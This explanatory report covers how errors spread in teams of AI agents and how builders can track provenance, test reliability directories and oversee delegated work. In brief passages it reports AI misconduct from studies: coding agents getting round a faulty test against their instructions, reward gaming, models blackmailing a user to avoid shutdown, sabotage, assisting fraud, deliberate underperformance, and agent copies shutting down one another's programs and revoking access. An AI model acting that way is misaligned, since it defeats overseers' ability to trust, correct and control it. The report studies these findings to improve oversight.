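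Agents that saw the counts chose differently from agents that did not, and the difference was on average about nine times as large as in a similar experiment with people. When the list also put popular songs at the top, the effect was about four times as large as with people. In that version, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that chose independently did. The crowds of agents were also less able than human crowds to correct themselves later. Models that reason before they answer herded much less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

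Songs have no right answer, though, and other studies have had more encouraging results. In the investment experiments in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), agents herded less than people. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied over 10,000 groups of agents and found that discussion made them more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. One explanation for the difference is that an agent can check another agent's mathematics by working through it, but has to open the contract to check a contract date.

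### How many independent opinions a team has

Even agents that never see one another's answers can make the same mistakes. We can measure this by recording a 1 for each question an agent gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right. The correlation between two agents' lists, ρ, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they get exactly the same questions wrong. If two agents are each wrong on 10% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 1%. If ρ is 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4%, so when one is wrong, the other has a 64% chance of being wrong too.

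For n agents with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If n measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m uncorrelated measurements with the same individual variance has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. With a correlation of 0.6, five agents count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent agents. Twenty count as about 1.6, and no number of such agents can count as more than 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

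Measured correlations are lower than 0.6 but still high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected if their errors had been unrelated. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. Giving more accurate models more weight barely helped.

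Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes by the same kind of measure. A correlated panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 models and prompts that labelled shop products was worth 2.6 votes, but it outperformed every member.

When several models get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. On a test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. Better models may make this worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are more alike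 among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Some of the measured agreement between models comes from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that 37 models all missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the test turned out to be at fault. Kohli's questions are also ones on which people often disagree, so agreement on contract work could well be different. A builder can measure it on the team's own test questions, if the agents make enough mistakes to compare.

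Correlation between agents can also come from sources other than shared training. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* traces herding among trading agents to the documents they have in common. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, show that if each agent pays attention to only a few others, the effective number of opinions stops growing even as more agents join.

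The formula also describes an average over many questions, and the correlation can be much higher on a particular question. The contracts team might have a modest correlation overall, but all three agents relied on one note for the cleaning contract's end date, so for that question ρ is 1 and the three agents count as one.

Copies of one model can be surprisingly alike in ordinary choices that nobody scripted. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs. They all decided to request a turn up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all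 run on the same model.

### Scripted liars and ordinary mistakes

Researchers often plant an error so they can trace it exactly. These experiments show how far an error spreads, but they don't measure how often agents make errors on their own.

Anthropic tested whether agents can work out that a source is lying. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, and could learn about the world only from four scripted scouts. The scouts' reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a program that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it.

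The overlap makes this possible, but the contracts team had none because only the search agent had read the contract. Lies may also be easier to catch than honest mistakes, because the other scouts had no reason to repeat the false reports, whereas three copies of one model may all make the same mistake, such as reading 03/04 as 3 April.

Bad practice can spread the way false facts do. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports on experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, in which coding agents faced a faulty test. Their instructions prohibited getting around the test, but they could report it. When the shared records included a colleague's shortcut that the grading system had accepted, 94% of agents broke the rule, compared with 4% when the records held only legitimate work. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84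 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments.

The main source on ordinary failures is the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts studied 150 logs from multi-agent systems working on programming and mathematics, and defined 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used these definitions to label 1,642 logs from seven systems. Problems with the system's design, such as repeating a step or not following the task instructions, made up about 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents made up about a third, and poor checking of the work made up most of the rest.

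*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), whose figures match these where the two overlap, gives a more detailed breakdown. Approving bad output made up 9.1% of failures, failing to ask for clarification 6.8%, and ignoring another agent's input 1.9%. This suggests that accepting too much was a more common problem for these agents than accepting too little. The labels don't show how far each error spread, though, and the systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, so the shares have probably changed.

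### Provenance on every claim

The cheapest protection for the contracts team would be to store each claim with its provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who passed it on and who checked it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cleaning contract ends on 3 April 2027 |
| Source | Cleaning contract, page 1: "03/04/2027" |
| How the agent got it | Read the date, assuming that the day comes first |
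| Read by | Search agent, configuration 7, 16 November 2026 |
| Used in | Notice deadline of 3 January; memo to the office manager |
| Checked against the source by | Nobody |

With this record, the orchestrator can count how many times the contract was read instead of how many agents gave the same answer. The three answers in December all come from one reading, so the orchestrator should tell the manager that one agent read the date and nobody has checked it. The third line also separates what the page contains from what the agent added. *Language-model agents' beliefs* recommends recording the same distinction when agents pass on summaries.

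Recording provenance adds some text to every claim and gives agents more to read. Software should fill in the document, page and time, since an agent may invent sources as well as dates. The evidence for provenance is mostly reasoning from cases. For example, Reid and colleagues argue that a label would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a real list. The judge accepted the rumour despite having the original material, which suggests that agents may not use the information they have, so it's safer for ordinary software to do the counting.

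### Separate answers and the original document

The orchestrator can also have agents answer before they see one another's answers. This helps with the cleaning contract only if each agent reads the contract for itself, without the shared note, which means three readings instead of one.

Hashemi and colleagues' experiment supports the idea. When agents saw no recommendation counts, two random halves of the crowd chose almost the same songs, so the large differences between crowds came from the counts. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debates between ten copies of a small model with a model correcting its own work alone. Working alone did better, and debate often did worse than a single isolated model on hard questions. The poor results of independent teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* don't count against this, since nobody compared those agents'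 answers.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test how far to trust agents' agreement after they have talked. The orchestrator asks an agent again without the other agents' messages, and gives its vote less weight if its answer changes. This requires another run for each agent. If agents answer separately in the first round, they should still talk afterwards, because they need to exchange facts that only one of them has.

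But having agents answer separately can't correct a mistake they share. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when agents work from the same limited information, no calculation on their outputs can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one. Telling the two apart takes a judgment from outside the group.

Going back to the original document therefore has the strongest case of these remedies, though it usually costs the most because it may take a person's time. Here the cost is small compared with what is at stake. If the company wants to leave the supplier, a $40 check by the contracts desk is worth paying for if the chance that the date is wrong is more than about one in 1,500. The check has to cover more than the date itself, because somebody who rereads "03/04/2027" may make the same assumption again. A later clause sets the contract's term at two years from 5 March 2025, which shows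 that the date means 4 March.

### Different models as checkers

A checker built on a different model is less likely to share the search agent's mistakes, but the gain is modest. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between mistakes was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, two agents from the same family are worth 1.31 independent opinions, and two from different families are worth 1.49.

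Choosing models for their differences can mean including a weaker one. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points below teams that used only the strong model. But Li and colleagues raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, when they took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models ranked 15th or lower. The strong models had been repeating one another, and the replacements raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%.

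A mixed panel is worth trying when the builder can test the whole panel on questions with known answers, but a single weak checker is harder to justify. For dates, a small program that flags every date that can be read two ways would probably help more than another model, and it would cost almost nothing.

### Withdrawing what a false claim supports

Suppose somebody at the contracts desk finds the mistake on 20 November, while there is still time to give notice. Correcting the shared note isn't enough, because the deadline and the memo still have the old dates. The provenance record makes it possible to follow the error forwards:

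1. Mark the claim as false, and leave the correct date and its source in the same place.
2. Follow the "used in" entries to everything that depends on it, and stop agents from using those items.
3. Redo the calculation and the memo from the corrected date.
4. Tell the people who received the old memo, since no software can make them forget it.
5. Remove any credit in the directory that agents earned by agreeing with the false date.

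Deleting the claim without leaving a correction is risky, because an agent that kept 3 April in its own memory could put it back. The agents in the AI Village held on to their belief through lasting memories and files despite being told otherwise, and the operators eventually banned o3 after months of false reports. In Vaid's largest networks, of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% after one planted violation. But Newsroom America reports that warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread, which is some reason to think visible corrections work.

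The main difficulty is keeping the "used in" entries complete. If an agent copies a date without recording it, the search will miss that copy. Reid and colleagues list a cruder method among their controls, which is to return the whole system to a state saved before the error. This needs no record of dependencies, but it discards all the good work done since then. None of these studies tested how much harm either method prevents, so this remedy has the weakest evidence, although it is the only one that deals with errors the others let through.

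### When suspicion silences the right answer

Most of these remedies make agents slower to accept any claim, so they can also hold back a correct claim that only one agent makes. Suppose the orchestrator rejects any claim that fewer than two agents support. This rule would block the search agent's incorrect report of 3 April at first, but accept it once the calculation agent repeated it. It would also block the email agent's correct report that the packaging fee is 5%, because no other agent supported it. Criticism from other agents can have the same effect without any rule. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which such criticism made a minority view collapse.

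This trade-off is a good reason not to tell agents to be more suspicious in general. Anthropic compares the problem to how courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. In its own tests, Mythos 5 did best both at spotting the lying scout and at hidden profiles, which suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed and that a model better at judging evidence can do both.

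The objection is much weaker when the orchestrator asks for the source of every claim, including the majority's. If three agents answer 3 April from one reading of the contract, and a fourth answers 4 March because of a letter from the supplier, each side has one source.

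## How to test whether the record helps

A directory takes work to maintain. Staff compare answers with signed documents, somebody updates the entries when a model changes, and agents spend part of their context reading them. To find out whether this is worthwhile, a company can test whether the directory is accurate, whether the agents share it, whether they act on it, and whether the team does better as a result. Running the tests in that order makes sense because an early failure often explains the later ones. If the agents ignore the directory, for instance, making it more accurate won't improve their answers.

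### Accuracy and agreement

To test accuracy, the builder can use the entries to predict next month's results. The search agent's record puts its accuracy at 96% for typed contracts and 38% for those with scanned amendments. Suppose the agent then gets 46 of 50 typed contracts right (92%) and 8 of 20 scanned ones (40%). An agent with 96% accuracy would make four or more mistakes in 50 contracts about 15% of the time, so neither gap is a good reason to change the entries.

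The builder should measure the gap for each type of task. A pooled entry would have predicted 82%, only five points above the actual overall rate of 77%, but it would have been far off for scanned contracts. The Brier score reflects such errors. It is the average of (prediction − result)², where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The separate entries score 0.12 and the pooled entry 0.18.

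To test agreement, the builder can ask each agent separately which agent should handle each of 50 sample tasks. Suppose the calculation and drafting agents give the same name for 80% of the tasks. If each of them names the search agent 80% of the time and each of the other two agents 10% of the time, they would agree on 66% of the tasks by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.41, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

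In a team with one central file, low agreement usually means that an agent has an outdated copy or never received a line it needed. High agreement is only weak evidence that the file is correct, because the agents may all have read the same wrong line. Agreement also matters less if the orchestrator makes all the assignments. The test is most useful for decisions that agents make themselves, such as whether the calculation agent accepts a clause without asking to see the original.

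### The swap test

To find out whether agents act on the directory, the builder can run the same tasks without a directory, with the true one, and with one whose entries are shuffled among the agents. In the shuffled version, the search agent's record might appear under the drafting agent's name. Suppose the scores are:

| Directory | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| True entries | 78% |
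| Shuffled entries | 77% |

Seven of the eight points gained with the directory remain when its entries are wrong, which the company would miss if it compared only the first two scores. Almost all the gain therefore comes from something other than knowing who knows what. The list of task types may remind the orchestrator to look for amendments, or the extra text may make it plan more carefully. A short checklist might then work just as well, with much less upkeep.

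The one-point difference between the true and shuffled directories could easily be chance. With 1,000 separate tasks in each condition, its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. Narrowing that to one point either way would take about 13,000 tasks per condition. Using the same tasks in every condition usually reduces the number needed, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

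With three agents, a random shuffle leaves every entry where it was one time in six, so it's better to rotate the entries so that each agent has another agent's. The builder should swap only the lines on ability and reliability, not the permissions. The tasks should be old questions with known answers, so that no supplier receives a wrong fee.

The builder should also log which agent received each task. If the assignments don't change after the swap, the orchestrator isn't using the entries. If they change but the score doesn't, the agents may be about equally good at these tasks, in which case even following the directory perfectly wouldn't help. This is close to Pappu and colleagues' distinction between identifying an expert and using one. If the score with shuffled entries falls well below 70%, the team is clearly following the directory, and a wrong entry can seriously hurt its performance.

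LLMA-Mem would be a good candidate for this test because Wu and colleagues tested its agent profiles only together with its stored procedures. Swapping the profiles while keeping the procedures the same would help show how much of the improvement depends on the profiles.

### Agents that ignored the record

In a related test, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, kept the record the same but changed which agent was right. An agent answered a question after seeing two peers' answers to it and their answers from five past rounds. In those rounds, one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The history didn't mark the answers as right or wrong, so the agent had to work that out. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on this task, rewarding them for correct final answers.

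They then changed only the current round. In one test, the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other peer gave the right one. An agent that relied on the record should do much worse here. In the other test, both peers were wrong. These are the results when the agent could also read the peers' reasoning:

| Model and subject | Peers as before | Peers reversed | Both peers wrong |
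|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, programming | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, programming | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Reversing the peers made little difference, so the models were mostly judging the answers themselves and making little use of the record. That worked as long as one peer was right. When both were wrong, Qwen's score in mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, although the same model scored 64.9% when Zhou and colleagues trained it to work alone. The peers' wrong answers seem to have led it to miss questions it could have solved.

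The mathematics percentages are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests the test had only 37 questions. If so, the 5.4-point drop after the reversal amounts to two questions and could be chance, but the fall to 48.7% amounts to 14 questions and is less likely to be. When the peers gave only their final answers, the reversal lowered the score by 8 to 11 points in three of the four cases and raised it by 8 points in the other, so the models may have used the record a little when they had no peer reasoning to judge.

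Ignoring the record sometimes leads to the right answer, as it did in the reversal test. An agent that can recognise a sound argument has less need to know who made it. The contracts team needs its directory most when an agent can't judge the answer from what it sees, as with the $40,000 packaging fee.

### Judging peers before seeing their answers

The remedy in *Epistemic Context Learning* has two steps. The agent first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the current question and the peers' answers, with the profiles instead of the history. Because it writes the profiles before it sees the new answers, it can't simply favour whichever peer looks most convincing now. Even without training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's programming score from 50.0% to 75.7% when peers gave only final answers, and from 66.2% to 74.3% when they also gave their reasoning.

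Zhou and colleagues then trained models with an extra reward for naming the most reliable peer at the end of the first step. On mathematics with final answers only, the trained one-step version scored 73.0%, the two-step version 75.7%, and the two-step version with the extra reward 81.1%. Adding that reward to the one-step version lowered its score to 62.2%. Zhou and colleagues say the model learned to earn the reward from cues in the current answers instead of using the history.

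They also ran a harder test with four peers and 90 questions on university subjects. One peer always argued for the right answer, and the other three argued persuasively for wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues trained the two Qwen models for this test and used the larger models as they were. These results are for peers that showed their reasoning:

| Model | Working alone | Peers, no history | Profile first | Profile first, trusted peer wrong |
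|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

Writing the profile first helped all five models. On the accuracy test, they named the reliable peer 82% to 100% of the time. On graduate-level science questions, the three larger models named it at least 85% of the time, but the two smaller Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Those questions are harder, so they probably had more trouble telling which past answers were right. With a directory that stores checked outcomes, they wouldn't need to work that out.

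The last column shows the danger of getting agents to use the record. When the trusted peer was wrong, four of the five models did worse than they had alone. The biggest drop on these university questions was from 96.7% to 46.7%, when Gemini 3 Flash saw only final answers and wrote its profile in its own format. GPT-5-mini held up best, and Zhou and colleagues think it is better at checking answers for itself.

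A similar problem appeared when all the peers were wrong. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% alone. With four wrong peers that gave only final answers, it scored 72.5% without the history and 35% after writing a profile. When Zhou and colleagues also gave it an answer it had worked out independently, the score rose to 55%, still far below its score alone. A model update that makes the search agent unreliable would put the contracts team in much the same position. Starting entries afresh after a change becomes more important as agents follow the directory more closely.

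The artificial setting made the record unusually useful. One peer was always right and three were always wrong, so it was easy to tell the good one from the rest. If one peer were right 90% of the time and another 70%, the better one would be ahead after five rounds only about two times in three, and the worse one would be ahead one time in ten. The peers also had no specialties, so a single grade was enough for each.

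The gains were smaller when all four peers tried to answer correctly, with Gemini 3 Flash as the strong peer and much smaller models as the other three. On the university questions, writing a profile first raised GPT-5.2's score from 85.6% to 86.7%, or one question in 90. On 40 science questions, it lowered a Gemini 3 Flash agent's score from 92.5% to 85%, perhaps partly because the strong peer ran on the same model and had little to add.

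### Comparing the team with one agent

Even a directory that the agents use well may not be worth its cost. The fairest comparison is with the best single agent on the same budget. Suppose the team answers 78% of questions correctly at $0.60 each, while the best single agent answers 75% correctly at $0.20. For $0.60, the single agent could answer three times and take a majority vote. If its mistakes were independent, it would then be right at least 84% of the time. In practice it will often repeat a mistake, so the builder has to run the comparison.

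The budget should include the directory's upkeep. If the team answers 4,000 questions a month and staff check 60 answers at $40 each, the checks add $0.60 to the cost of each answer, which doubles it. The company would need some of those checks anyway to know how well its agents were doing, so only the extra ones belong in the directory's budget.

An overall score can also hide where the directory helps. If the directory raises accuracy by 40 points on contracts with scanned amendments, and these make up 5% of the questions, the overall score rises by only two points. Those two points may still be worth more than the rest of the score if they prevent $20,000 mistakes, so the builder should compare the total cost of mistakes as well as the share of right answers.

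### When the measure is wrong

All of these tests depend on measuring the right thing, and researchers who study people still disagree about how to do that. Lewis and Herndon treat specialization, credibility and coordination only as signs of a transactive memory system. They argue that a rise in a group's specialization score, for example, doesn't show that its system is developing. To study how a system develops or works, they recommend measuring its structure and processes directly.

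Three studies covering 223 groups give this advice some support. In the first, a common way of building transactive memory appeared to change only credibility and how much the groups knew, with no clear effect on knowledge of who knew what. In the other two, groups performed better when they knew more, when their members' knowledge differed more, and when they coordinated well. A questionnaire that covers only the three signs could miss part of what makes these groups succeed.

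Zhou and Pazos (2020), however, combined the results of earlier studies in *Empirical Perspectives of Transactive Memory Systems* and found that the relationship between transactive memory and team outcomes didn't depend on the measure used. But two measures can predict success equally well without measuring the same thing. Zhou and Pazos also found that transactive memory was more strongly linked to how members felt about their team than to performance, which is what a company running AI agents mainly cares about.

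Builders can largely avoid this dispute because they can read an agent team's directory. They can measure its accuracy and the agents' agreement directly, as *Transactive memory in organizational groups* did with people, so a questionnaire for the agents would add little.

Automatic scoring is a more serious problem for agent teams. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The error rate nearly doubled when each agent received the others' messages, and an earlier version of the study concluded that the booking agent had spread its error to its teammates.

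But the language model that judged the answers flagged every statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. If the planner wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", the judge counted an error against the planner. Rodrigues had three other models label each fact again and separate the values an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to somebody else:

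| Share of facts | No messages | All messages shared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |
| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Wrong value reported as someone else's | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |

Of the 50 messages from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave only the right destination. A wrong destination also implies a wrong airport, so it affects two of the six facts. The teammates wrote five of every eight messages that the judges scored. If all of those messages mentioned both wrong values, the error rate would rise by 2/6 × 5/8, or 20.8 percentage points, even if no teammate believed them. Such reports actually added 20.4 points.

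Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. The new result is also limited because it comes from only ten trials with shared messages, and people haven't yet checked the labels. In 40 newer trials per condition, sharing messages lowered the rate of errors that agents stated as their own by 5.1 points when two judges had to agree on each error, but raised it by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. Some errors may spread, but the evidence no longer supports an effect close to the original 26.5 points.

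The same mistake could corrupt the contracts team's directory. Suppose the email agent writes that the search agent found a fee of $40,000 but the supplier's email implies $20,000. A judge that flags every wrong figure would mark down the email agent's record for quoting the $40,000, even though the agent was pointing out the error. Over time, the directory would favour agents that don't report disagreements. The mistake could also distort the swap test, because a true directory may lead agents to mention one another's errors more often, and the judge would count that as a drop in quality.

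To prevent this, Rodrigues recommends labelling each fact as right, absent, attributed to another source, or wrong and presented as the agent's own view, and counting only the last as an error. This still takes one call to the judge per answer. The builder should also test whether the judge catches answers in which an agent has adopted a teammate's mistake. Rodrigues's own check didn't establish that it does, because 97% of the difference detected came from the booking agent, which had been instructed to state the wrong values.

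## What people overseeing delegated work need to know

Suppose the contracts desk has read the scanned amendment, and the agents tell the head of procurement in one sentence that ending the packaging contract early will cost $20,000. This figure is right, but the earlier reply, which gave the wrong fee of $40,000, was worded just as confidently. Neither reply shows which agent supplied which part, why the orchestrator chose that agent, or whether anybody opened the scan. The person who signs the notice needs those facts in a form that takes a minute to read.

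### The smallest useful log

Besides a claim's provenance, an overseer needs to know how the orchestrator assigned the work and who answers for the result. For the packaging fee, the log might be:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what? | Head of procurement, 18 November: the fee for a formal notice |
| Who supplied each part? | Search agent, configuration 7: the 2021 clause and the location of the scan. Contracts desk: the 5% rate. Calculation agent: 5% of $400,000. Drafting agent: the wording |
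| Why did the orchestrator choose them? | Directory of 13 November: the search agent can't read scans, so the scan went to the desk |
| What did the calculation agent have when it acted? | The clause, the desk's note on the amendment, and a remaining value of $400,000 from the finance system |
| Who checked it? | The desk compared the rate with the scan. Nobody checked the remaining value |
| Who answers for it? | Head of procurement for the notice, the builder for the agents' configuration |

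The fifth line is probably the most useful. The fee depends on both the rate and the remaining value, and the desk checked only the rate, so the head of procurement knows to ask about the remaining value before paying.

Logs built for research usually hold less than an overseer needs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in agent teams, describes each step by its number, input, output and acting agent. These details show who did what, but not whether the orchestrator followed a wrong directory entry or ignored a right one. The log should also keep the version of the directory that the orchestrator used, because someone may correct the entry before anyone investigates.

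### Finding the step that went wrong

When an answer is wrong, somebody has to find the cause in the log. This is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. Their best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

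Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, ran current models on the same collection. The short logs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short logs, right agent | Short logs, right step | Long logs, right agent | Long logs, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
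| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

This is progress, and far better than picking one of 29 steps at random. The scores on long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so there were probably only 28 long logs, and small differences between the models mean little.

Staff can use a model that correctly identifies the agent behind a failure four times in five to decide where to look first, but the model shouldn't update the directory. Suppose the team has 50 failures and the calculation agent caused none of them. If the model attributes nine of them to the wrong agent, and about half of those nine to the calculation agent, that agent's record will wrongly show four or five failures.

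Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 7B, as it read the short logs. The classifier found the right step 48% of the time, while the best way of asking the model directly found it 14% of the time. They conclude that the model contains information about the failure that doesn't appear in its answers. That may be so, but some of the gap could come from training, because the classifier had learned from logs with the answers marked and the model had not. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't use this method, because it can't read the model's internal activity.

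Researchers also disagree somewhat about what counts as the cause of a failure. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest mistake that led to the wrong result. In the original packaging error, the search agent made that mistake when it returned the 2021 clause without the amendment. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* looks for the first step after which the team could no longer succeed. Somebody could still have opened the scan after the search agent finished, so by this definition the failure came when the drafting agent sent the reply. The first definition is better for deciding whose record should change, and the second for deciding where to put a check.

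Some failures have no single cause under either definition. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish incomplete records, complete records in which the decisive step is hard to identify, and harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions. They say better record-keeping can deal with the first two. The results above suggest this is too optimistic, since the models had the transcripts and still usually missed the decisive step in long ones.

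### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

Economists have studied the overseer's position for decades as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) gives work to another (the agent), who knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that AI teams fit this description, whether the principal is a person or an orchestrator.

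Before the assignment, the agent may have qualities that the principal can't see, which economists call adverse selection. For example, a used-car seller may know about a fault that the buyer doesn't. After the assignment, the agent may act in ways that the principal can't see, as when an employee slacks off. Economists call this moral hazard. In the contracts team, the principal couldn't see before the assignment that the search agent had trouble with scans. Afterwards, the principal can't see whether the agent read the whole contract or stopped at the first clause that mentioned a fee.

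Rauba and colleagues argue that an orchestrator can't rely on reading everything the agents do, because its context is limited, nobody can reliably work out a model's reasoning from its internal numbers, and a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Even with perfect access, an orchestrator that reviewed every step would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

Economists' usual remedy is to change the rewards. Rauba and colleagues illustrate this with a gold mine, where a find is worth either $2,000 or $500 and the owner can't see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage, the miner puts in little effort, the chance of the larger find is one in three, and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile, which raises the chance to two in three. The owner then expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

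This remedy assumes that the agent's goals differ from the principal's, and the evidence for that is mixed. In last year's experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) add four newer cases, in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These cases show that a model can act against the people it works for, but they don't show how often it would do so in a task like looking up termination fees. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests and recognise when they are being tested.

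The instructions people give can also cause conflict, even between agents with no secret goals. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to convert a program on a shared machine to a different programming language, and only one version could run at the end. The copies didn't know about one another at first. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report, each copy assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began shutting down one another's programs and removing one another's access. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, in which the agents cleaned up, apologised and asked people to step in. A shared list of who was doing what, and for whom, might have prevented the conflict.

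In Anthropic's simulations of a consultancy and a software team, groups of agents working towards a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. An overseer who has tested each agent alone may therefore not know how the team will behave.

About half of the principal-agent argument still applies if the agents only make mistakes. Rauba and colleagues write that hidden information causes no trouble when agents report truthfully and share the principal's goals. The packaging contract is a counterexample, because the search agent quoted the 2021 clause accurately and the company still got the wrong fee. Testing agents before they get work and monitoring them afterwards are worthwhile whatever the agents want, but rewards can't make up for a missing ability, such as reading scans. An agent that is merely fallible makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone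 is watching, while an agent with its own goals may behave better during a test. Random checks that look like ordinary work cover both possibilities with little extra effort.

### When each person has a separate agent

Goals conflict openly when several people send their own agents to use the same resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in four simulated environments with 77 scenarios. Either a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could exchange messages in some runs and not in others. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when they could:

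| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for all | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI computing | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
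| A group meal order or booking | One user's particular request honoured | About twice the separate agents' rate | |

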